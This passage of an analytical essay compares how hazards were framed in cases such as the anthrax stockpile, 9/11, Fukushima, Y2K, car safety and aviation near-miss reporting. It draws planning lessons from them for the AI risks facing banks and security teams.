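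GAO gives several less dramatic reasons than fear of bioterrorism for the spending on anthrax and smallpox products, so that fear may not explain why hospitals lacked masks. Anthrax vaccine expires after four years and a smallpox pill after seven, so the department has to keep buying them. Hardly anyone else does, and manufacturers might stop production without the government's orders. A 2016 review listed five products that the department should buy partly to keep production going. Four were for anthrax or smallpox, and they cost $1.7 billion. Masks have a large ordinary market, which is a sensible reason to spend less public money on them, although in a pandemic every country tries to buy from that market at once.

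Another explanation is that suppliers had too much influence. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* summarises reporting based on more than 40,000 pages of documents. The Times found that the financial interests of some biotech companies largely drove budget decisions. It also found that nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget over a decade went to anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent, while masks were repeatedly passed over for funding.

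These explanations work together. The anthrax letters helped to create a programme, and the programme created a supplier that depended on it. The supplier and the expiry dates would then have sustained the spending even if officials had stopped being afraid. A frightening event can shape a budget for 20 years in this way. Security managers who buy a specialised product after an alarming report can also keep paying for it after the alarm has passed, because the subscription comes up for renewal every year.

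Framing probably explains why the stockpile concentrated on bioterrorism, but less of why it ran so short of masks. Most of its protective equipment had been bought during the 2009 flu pandemic, so officials knew what a pandemic required. They told GAO that they could not afford everything on their list, and that the stockpile was not designed to supply the whole country through a long emergency. The smallpox spending also proved useful, because the government used the vaccine during the 2022 monkeypox outbreak.

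### Hijackings before 2001

In the second group of disasters, planners trusted what had usually happened and didn't prepare for something far worse. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported in 2004 that the most important failure was a lack of imagination. The House committee on Katrina later compared this with its own finding that the government had failed in 2005 through a lack of initiative. The committee thought imagination and initiative both depended on a willingness to act on imperfect information. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Organized for Failure* (2006) opens with this passage.

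For decades most hijackers had wanted something, such as money, a flight to another country or the release of prisoners. Airlines therefore taught crews to cooperate, land the plane and let someone negotiate. This suited the hijackings they knew about and probably saved lives. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered whether Osama bin Laden's followers might carry out a suicide hijacking. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for prisoners, and assumed it would be "an option of last resort".

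Some people had imagined an attack like September 11 before it happened. Algerian hijackers in 1994 had apparently meant to crash an airliner in Paris, and Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, had worried about aircraft as weapons since at least the 1996 Olympics. He told the 9/11 Commission that this concern came more from Tom Clancy's thrillers than from intelligence warnings. But no agency had acted on the possibility, for example by looking for suspicious flight students or changing the instructions given to crews.

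The commission wanted agencies to make imagination a routine. Its method, which intelligence analysts had developed after the attack on Pearl Harbor, has four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Work out what signs would appear if someone were preparing the most dangerous versions.
3. Collect information about those signs where possible.
4. Put defences in place that would stop the worst attacks, or at least give earlier warning.

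The second and third steps separate this from a scary story. A bank could apply the same process to a scenario in which AI agents attack it, and would finish with a list of things to look for in its logs.

The 9/11 Commission found failures of policy, capability and management as well as imagination. The CIA knew in early 2000 that one of the future hijackers had a US visa, but nobody put him on a watch list until August 2001. Agents could have caught him without imagining that a plane could be used as a missile. Better cockpit doors would also have helped against ordinary hijackers. Clarke pointed out that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one of many speculative theories, and that officials who followed up all of them would have had little time for anything else.

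### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, it assumed that the highest tsunami would be 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. TEPCO later raised the figure to about 6 metres, still well below the 10-metre-high ground on which the main reactor buildings stood.

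In 2002 a Japanese government research body warned that a very large earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeast coast, including stretches with no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Managers decided that the estimate was too uncertain to act on and asked a society of civil engineers to study the method. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator about the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about 14 or 15 metres flooded the plant and knocked out most of the emergency generators, several of which were in basements, and three reactors melted down.

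An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made. It put much of the blame on collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government, which left nobody able to force the company to act. This is the main alternative to the explanation that TEPCO simply trusted past records too much. TEPCO would also have had to pay for a sea wall, which gave it a good reason to doubt the evidence that a large wave was possible.

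The courts did not think the estimate was good enough to act on, at least for criminal purposes. Prosecutors argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until they had protected it, and in 2025 Japan's Supreme Court let the acquittals of two of them stand. Stopping a power station because of a disputed calculation is a lot to ask, but TEPCO had cheaper options, such as making the generator rooms watertight. One air-cooled generator, on higher ground by reactor 6, survived the wave and kept reactors 5 and 6 safe.

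The Onagawa plant belonged to another company and was closer to the earthquake. It survived a wave of about 13 metres because its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea. They had considered old tsunamis, including one in the year 869. TEPCO's original planners were misled by past experience partly because they had looked at so little of it.

After 2001, US regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for an attack that destroyed a large part of the site, for instance by keeping portable pumps. The parliamentary commission also found that Japan's regulator knew about these measures but didn't pass them on. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had done so and TEPCO had adopted them. Planning for a spectacular attack would have helped against a tsunami, as planning for a large pipe break had helped to contain a small leak at Three Mile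 Island.

### Forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI have recently made a mistake like TEPCO's, though without comparable harm. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Todd writes about advanced AI and had expected faster progress than most forecasters. Superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

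| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |

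(The length of a task is the time it takes a person.)

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by its AI. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

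Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, and the new pace continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so he mistook low scores for slow progress.

Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of predictions for the end of 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Most of the other medians were fairly close. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low, so the survey's general accuracy offers security teams little reassurance.

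These results concern what AI can do, not how much harm it causes. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Criminals on open forums were still struggling to use AI for hacking in mid-2026, months after models had become very good at finding software flaws. So Todd's scores are not evidence that the dramatic accounts of AI risk are correct. They are better evidence against the kind of planning in which a bank prepares for slightly more of last year's attacks.

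Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the results favor the view he has argued since 2025, that AI was advancing quickly, though he admits his own numbers were too low. He also counts the *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it described. That comparison covers only the scenario's early steps and is little evidence about whether its catastrophic ending will happen.

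### How small a chance planners can ignore

Price (2024), one of the two philosophers who replied to Nature's editorial about AI doomsday, argues that for dangers like these, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, he complains that scientists all know the slogan "correlation is not causation" but have no slogan for this rule, and offers his title as one.

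Suppose a company could avoid a loss entirely by spending $100,000 to assess the danger. If the loss would be $2 million, the assessment is worth paying for when the chance of the loss is above 1 in 20. If the loss would be $2 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. Managers who dismiss the second danger as "very unlikely" may be right about the odds and still make an expensive mistake by skipping the assessment.

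Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and the night before the launch in January 1986 they argued for a delay. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked put it at about 1 in 100.

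He applies the rule to AI by comparing it with commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the whole species. The limit is hard to apply because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, and one in 10 million per model, per year and per century are very different standards. But leading scientists' estimates of the danger are so much higher than any of these that the choice hardly affects his argument.

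A well-known objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if a big enough disaster justifies attention however unlikely it is, anyone can demand attention by inventing one. Price replies that experts don't think the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny, and that planners have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He accepts that such probabilities are rough, but points out that they always are for new technologies, and that doing nothing is also a decision. This is a persuasive reason to investigate, but it doesn't make a figure like Hubinger's 10 percent any more reliable.

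The rule also gives less guidance on budgets than it might seem to. A biological attack on an American city would be catastrophic, so the same reasoning would have supported the terrorism exercises and the anthrax vaccine. Price accepts that limited money forces choices, and he recommends that people working on present and future AI risks plan together. He doesn't say how they should divide the money when several disasters all meet the low threshold.

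Investigating a danger can cost much less than defending against it, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower probability. In the $2 billion example, a $200 million defence would be worth buying only if the chance of the loss were above 1 in 10, but the $100,000 assessment was worthwhile at 1 in 20,000. Price's comparison with a hospital emergency room applies to investigation. Doctors test many patients whose chest pain turns out to be nothing, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test, but they don't operate on every patient with chest pain.

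Thiokol's engineers also asked for a modest precaution. They wanted NASA to wait for warmer weather, which would have meant some delay and embarrassment. TEPCO could have protected its generators for much less than it would have cost to build a sea wall or shut the plant. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, or rehearsing how a bank would work without its computers, is similarly cheap compared with the losses it might prevent. Stopping the development of frontier models would cost far more and achieve little if rivals carried on, so the people proposing it need better evidence than the people proposing a test.

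## Framings that improved preparation for earlier technologies

Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who had given them a precise warning. By contrast, preparation improved after people changed how they described the year 2000 computer problem, car crashes and near misses in aviation. That alone doesn't prove that the new descriptions caused the improvements.

### A fault with a date

The Y2K problem arose because early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so 1975 became 75. On 1 January 2000, a program written this way would read "00" as 1900, and might then miscalculate a pension, reject a payment or stop working.

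Programmers knew about the Y2K fault long before anyone organised to fix it. Time's *The History And The Hype* contrasts warnings from two of them. In 1979 Robert Bemer warned that programs without the first two digits of the year "may well fail from ambiguity", but few people acted. Twenty years later Peter de Jager was warning that the world economy would stop and people would have no water or power. By then people were listening, perhaps because of the ominous tone or because 2000 was so close.

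De Jager's experience is a slightly better test of whether tone matters. He told IT World Canada that his first article on the subject, in March 1993, got little attention. That September the magazine Computerworld published another under the headline "Doomsday 2000", which he hadn't chosen, and people noticed. The deadline was only six months closer, so it can't explain much of the difference. But this is one man's memory of two articles. He also says the second article was rather boring, because it described a problem to fix and didn't mention businesses failing, so the dramatic headline may have drawn readers to a mundane account.

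The US government's Y2K repairs became serious once particular people were accountable for them. According to a U.S. Senate report, Senator Robert Bennett asked President Clinton in November 1997 to appoint a Y2K "czar". Three months later Clinton signed an executive order, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), that made each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's critical programmes. Each department also had to name an official with the authority to commit its resources, and Clinton wanted a progress report at least every quarter.

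GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes how agencies did the work.

1. *List the systems.* The chair of Clinton's Y2K council, John Koskinen, said no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems before Y2K.
2. *Rank them.* Agencies decided which systems they couldn't do without. The housing department also ranked the connections between its systems and other organisations' by risk.
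3. *Repair and test.* Programmers corrected or replaced the software, then ran it with the date set forward.
4. *Get someone else to check.* Auditors at the Defense Department alone wrote more than 200 reports.
5. *Plan for failure.* Staff worked out how to keep services running if a system broke anyway.

In May 1997, 21 percent of the critical systems at the 24 largest federal agencies were ready for Y2K, and by December 1999, 99.9 percent were. A House subcommittee gave the agencies report cards, and the Energy Department said the grades got its senior managers' attention. Congress also limited the legal liability companies faced for what they disclosed about Y2K, because fear of lawsuits had stopped them from sharing what they knew.

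The public grew calmer as the work went on. Gallup (1999) found that the share of Americans who had heard "a great deal" about Y2K rose from 39 to 64 percent between December 1998 and August 1999, while the share who expected major problems fell from 34 to 11 percent. Public alarm may have helped start the work, but it can't have kept agencies working on it through 1999. Even so, the share who said they would probably stockpile food and water rose from 26 to 36 percent, so some people planned for a disaster they thought unlikely.

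### Whether the repairs prevented a disaster

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A system for processing spy-satellite data failed for about three days. Equipment that warns pilots of dangerous winds broke down at eight sites for about two hours. GAO thought this outage could have affected flights in severe weather. Doctors and hospitals sent Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

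In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K* (2000), Koskinen credited the repairs with preventing massive disruption. The Australian economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K scare* (2004), pointing out that countries that had done much less fared about as well. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid both Italy and Germany around New Year. Eastern European countries had done almost nothing. None of these countries suffered serious failures. Quiggin thought most organisations should have repaired a few critical systems and fixed the rest if they broke.

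He also argued that the evidence was available in time. Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted concern about Y2K, expected 35 percent of failures during 1999, when many systems would already be handling dates in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure that year, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That goes a little too far, because even if three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there was about a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six more to come. The lack of reported critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence against a handful of serious failures.

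Officials had several answers to the comparison between countries. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that late starters paid much less. In 1996 experts had estimated repairs at $1 to $2 per line of business code, but better tools eventually cut the cost to a few pennies. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, added that outsiders had underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months. Some countries had set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

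These answers explain much of the gap in spending but probably not all of it. After adjusting for the number of automated systems in each country, the center's index of spending still ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of about 160 to 1. If the price of repairs fell from $1.50 a line to five cents, that would account for a ratio of only 30 to 1. Although somebody had to pay the high early price, Quiggin also asked why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, didn't wait for the cheaper tools too.

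Much of the doomsday talk concerned chips inside lifts, power stations and aircraft. Experts had predicted that 2 to 3 percent of these chips would fail, but tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent, according to the Senate committee. The committee still judged the estimated $100 billion that the United States spent necessary, given what people knew in 1998. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research company IDC put the worldwide cost of overstating the problem at $70 billion, about a fifth of the $320 billion that IDC thought the world had spent. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission replied that IDC had drawn its conclusion from countries that depended much less on technology.

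The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepts that date-critical systems needed repair but objects to the rest of the work. He sat on the board of a government body that mostly published reports, and its instructions included checking the microwave ovens. Nobody has seriously evaluated the costs and benefits, so the size of the waste is uncertain. But agencies that ranked their systems had a reason to leave the ovens until last, unlike people who expected civilisation to collapse.

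Incentives made the overspending worse. A manager who advised waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and might face a lawsuit if something did. A manager who spent too much could always say the spending was why nothing went wrong that night. Security managers face the same incentives after an alarming report about AI.

### From careless drivers to the energy of a crash

For decades, American road-safety campaigns mostly told drivers to be careful. William Haddon, a public health doctor, asked what injures people in a crash. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, a later paper in the same tradition, compares this question to finding the cause of a disease. It identifies mechanical energy as the cause of most injuries and credits Hugh De Haven, who had studied how people survived falls from great heights.

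A seat belt reduces the force on a driver in a crash by stopping him over a longer distance. Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) hits a wall, and its front crumples by half a metre. A driver held to his seat by a belt stops over roughly that distance. His average deceleration is the square of his speed divided by twice the distance, or 13.4² / (2 × 0.5), which is about 180 metres per second squared, or 18 times the force of gravity. A driver without a belt keeps moving until he hits the dashboard and stops in perhaps five centimetres, at over 180 times the force of gravity. The belted driver will probably live, even though both made the same mistake and lost the same energy.

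In remarks published by AAAM (2021), a society for automotive medicine, Haddon said people could survive the overwhelming majority of fatal road impacts "if properly packaged". He divided the problem into what happens before, during and after a crash, and thought working only on preventing crashes was far too narrow.

The lawyer Ralph Nader gave the dramatic account in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew to be dangerous. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed a vehicle safety law that September, and Haddon became the first head of the agency that enforced it. The scandal made legislators willing to act, and researchers already knew how to make cars safer.

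Cars built from January 1968 had to have seat belts, padded dashboards, stronger door latches, steering columns that collapse instead of spearing the driver, and windscreens that a head is less likely to go through. Federal figures show how US road deaths per mile driven changed.

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Average yearly fall in the rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
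| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.1 | – |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.2 | 3.6% |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.3 | 3.5% |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.5 | 3.8% |

The long decline in the traffic death rate is poor evidence that federal car standards worked. The rate fell by almost three-quarters between 1966 and 2000, but it had fallen just as quickly between 1930 and 1950, when there were no federal standards. The change in trend around 1966 is more suggestive, because the decline had slowed and the rate even rose between 1961 and 1966 before it began to fall quickly again.

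Other changes also saved lives. The government built motorways that separate opposing traffic, lowered the speed limit during the 1970s oil crisis and pressed states to raise the drinking age in the 1980s. Ambulance crews and hospitals got better at treating injuries. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards hadn't reduced the death rate, because people in safer cars drove less carefully and endangered pedestrians.

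Studies of particular equipment are better evidence, because researchers can compare similar crashes in cars with and without it. The CDC cites an estimate that federal vehicle standards based on Haddon's approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. That period begins eight years before the first standards took effect, so the total must include some lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. Even if the estimate is much too high, the benefit could still be very large.

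Seat belts also show the limits of safety equipment that people have to choose to use. In the early 1980s fewer than one American driver in six wore one, and use rose sharply only after states began to require it in 1984. A collapsing steering column needed no action from drivers, so it protected all of them from the first day. Likewise, a bank might get more protection from a payment system that blocks transfers to a new account until someone has checked it than from reminding staff to ring back to confirm requests.

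### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into Mount Weather, in Virginia, while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

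Pilots had good reason not to confess to the FAA, which punishes them for breaking rules. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to make or enforce rules, to act as a neutral third party and run the system for collecting such warnings. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a report of an incident that seemed unsafe.
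2. NASA passes reports of accidents to the government's accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. The system doesn't protect people who send these.
3. Analysts study the other reports and remove details that could identify anyone.
4. If a report reveals a hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts someone who can correct it.
5. NASA publishes lessons in a newsletter and adds some reports to a public database. Fewer than 20 percent get that far, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

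Pilots report partly to help other pilots and partly to protect themselves. AIN's *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity stops the FAA from using what a pilot told NASA as evidence against the pilot. Transactional immunity applies when the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot didn't break the rule deliberately, reported the incident within ten days and hasn't committed another violation in the past five years.

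The FAA treats filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" (quoted in NASA, 2016). Under this framing, an airline pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has broken a rule but has also learned something that could keep another crew from flying into a mountain.

By September 2017, people had sent in more than 1,485,000 reports and NASA had issued more than 6,350 alerts (NASA, 2017), or about one for every 234 reports. Those figures show that warnings now reach people outside the airline where something went wrong, but they don't measure how often the recipients fixed the hazard or how many crashes the warnings prevented. Fatal airline accidents in the United States have become much rarer since 1976, partly because of cockpit alarms that warn of approaching ground, better simulators and better radar.

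The reports also can't be used to estimate accident rates. Suppose that in one year 1,000 crews fly at the wrong altitude and another 1,000 misread a fuel gauge. Controllers can see an altitude error on radar, so 40 percent of the first group report it to gain immunity. Nobody else would know about the misread gauge, so only 5 percent of the second group report it. NASA would receive 400 reports of one mistake and 50 of the other, although they were equally common. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports. It also notes that many airlines now monitor flight data automatically and encourage crews to explain anything unusual, which may change what pilots send to NASA.

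A single report can still justify a correction. If a chart misled one crew, the publisher can fix it without knowing how many others it misled. Similarly, one well-documented scam in the AI Incident Database can show a bank which check to add. However, the database offers reporters nothing like the FAA's immunity, so a company whose own model nearly caused harm has little reason to report the incident.

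### What the three cases have in common

Y2K, car safety and near-miss reporting share several features that a general warning about dangerous computers, roads or aircraft would lack.

| | Y2K | Car safety | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific failure | A program reads "00" as 1900 | The driver's chest hits the steering column | A crew misunderstands an instruction and descends too early |
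| Action | List, repair and test systems | Fit a column that collapses | Report it, then correct the instruction |
| Responsible party | A named official in each agency | The manufacturer | NASA for passing on the warning, and whoever can fix the hazard |
| Deadline | 31 December 1999 | Cars built from January 1968 | Ten days to report, none for the repair |

All three cases are successes, so the features might be just as common in failures. Comparing these cases with others that lacked one of the features is a rough way to find out which features matter.

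*A specific failure.* Y2K fears about chips were much vaguer than those about payroll software. Nobody knew at first which devices used dates, so organisations checked even fax machines. They eventually found that serious risks were confined to a few situations. The vague fears therefore justified checking, but not large-scale repairs.

In 2002 the US government introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorism risk. Officials raised it to orange several times, usually without telling the public what to do differently, and the scheme was widely mocked. In 2011 the government replaced it with alerts that describe a particular threat, suggest steps to take and expire on a set date. The newer alerts contain the elements of efficacy information, which tells people how they can protect themselves, but it is unclear whether the change has made anyone safer.

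*A responsible party.* The United pilots who missed Mount Weather had described a specific danger, and an airline could have told its crews how to avoid it. The warning failed because nobody had the job of passing it on. The FAA's Y2K work is an even closer comparison, because it shows the same agency with and without a responsible office. In January 1998 GAO found that the FAA had no central management for the work, an incomplete inventory and no milestones, and was severely behind. The FAA then set up a programme office with authority over its divisions, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent. The approaching deadline and GAO's criticism probably helped too.

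*A deadline.* In May 1998, three months after his Y2K order, Clinton set a goal of protecting the country's critical infrastructure from attack, including attack by computer, within five years. GAO hoped agencies would carry over their habits from Y2K. Many of the same officials were involved, but the money was harder to find, and federal computer security has stayed on GAO's list of high-risk problems ever since. Clinton's goal also had a deadline, but unlike 2000 it could be postponed, and nothing in particular would happen on the day if agencies missed it.

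A deadline isn't always necessary. NASA has collected aviation safety reports for half a century without one, because new mistakes occur every day. A fixed date can even harm ongoing work. Governments closed many Y2K programmes within months of the new year, which was sensible because the problem was over, but doing the same with software patching or fraud prevention would be a mistake.

The move to post-quantum cryptography falls in between. IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) reports that NIST wants organisations to update their encryption by 2035, a task the consultancy Deloitte calls "Y2Q". Each organisation can list its systems, replace the old methods and put someone in charge, much as agencies did in 1998. But officials chose the 2035 date without knowing when anyone could break the old encryption, and after the joint statement of December 2026 that date looks much too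 late for the most important systems.
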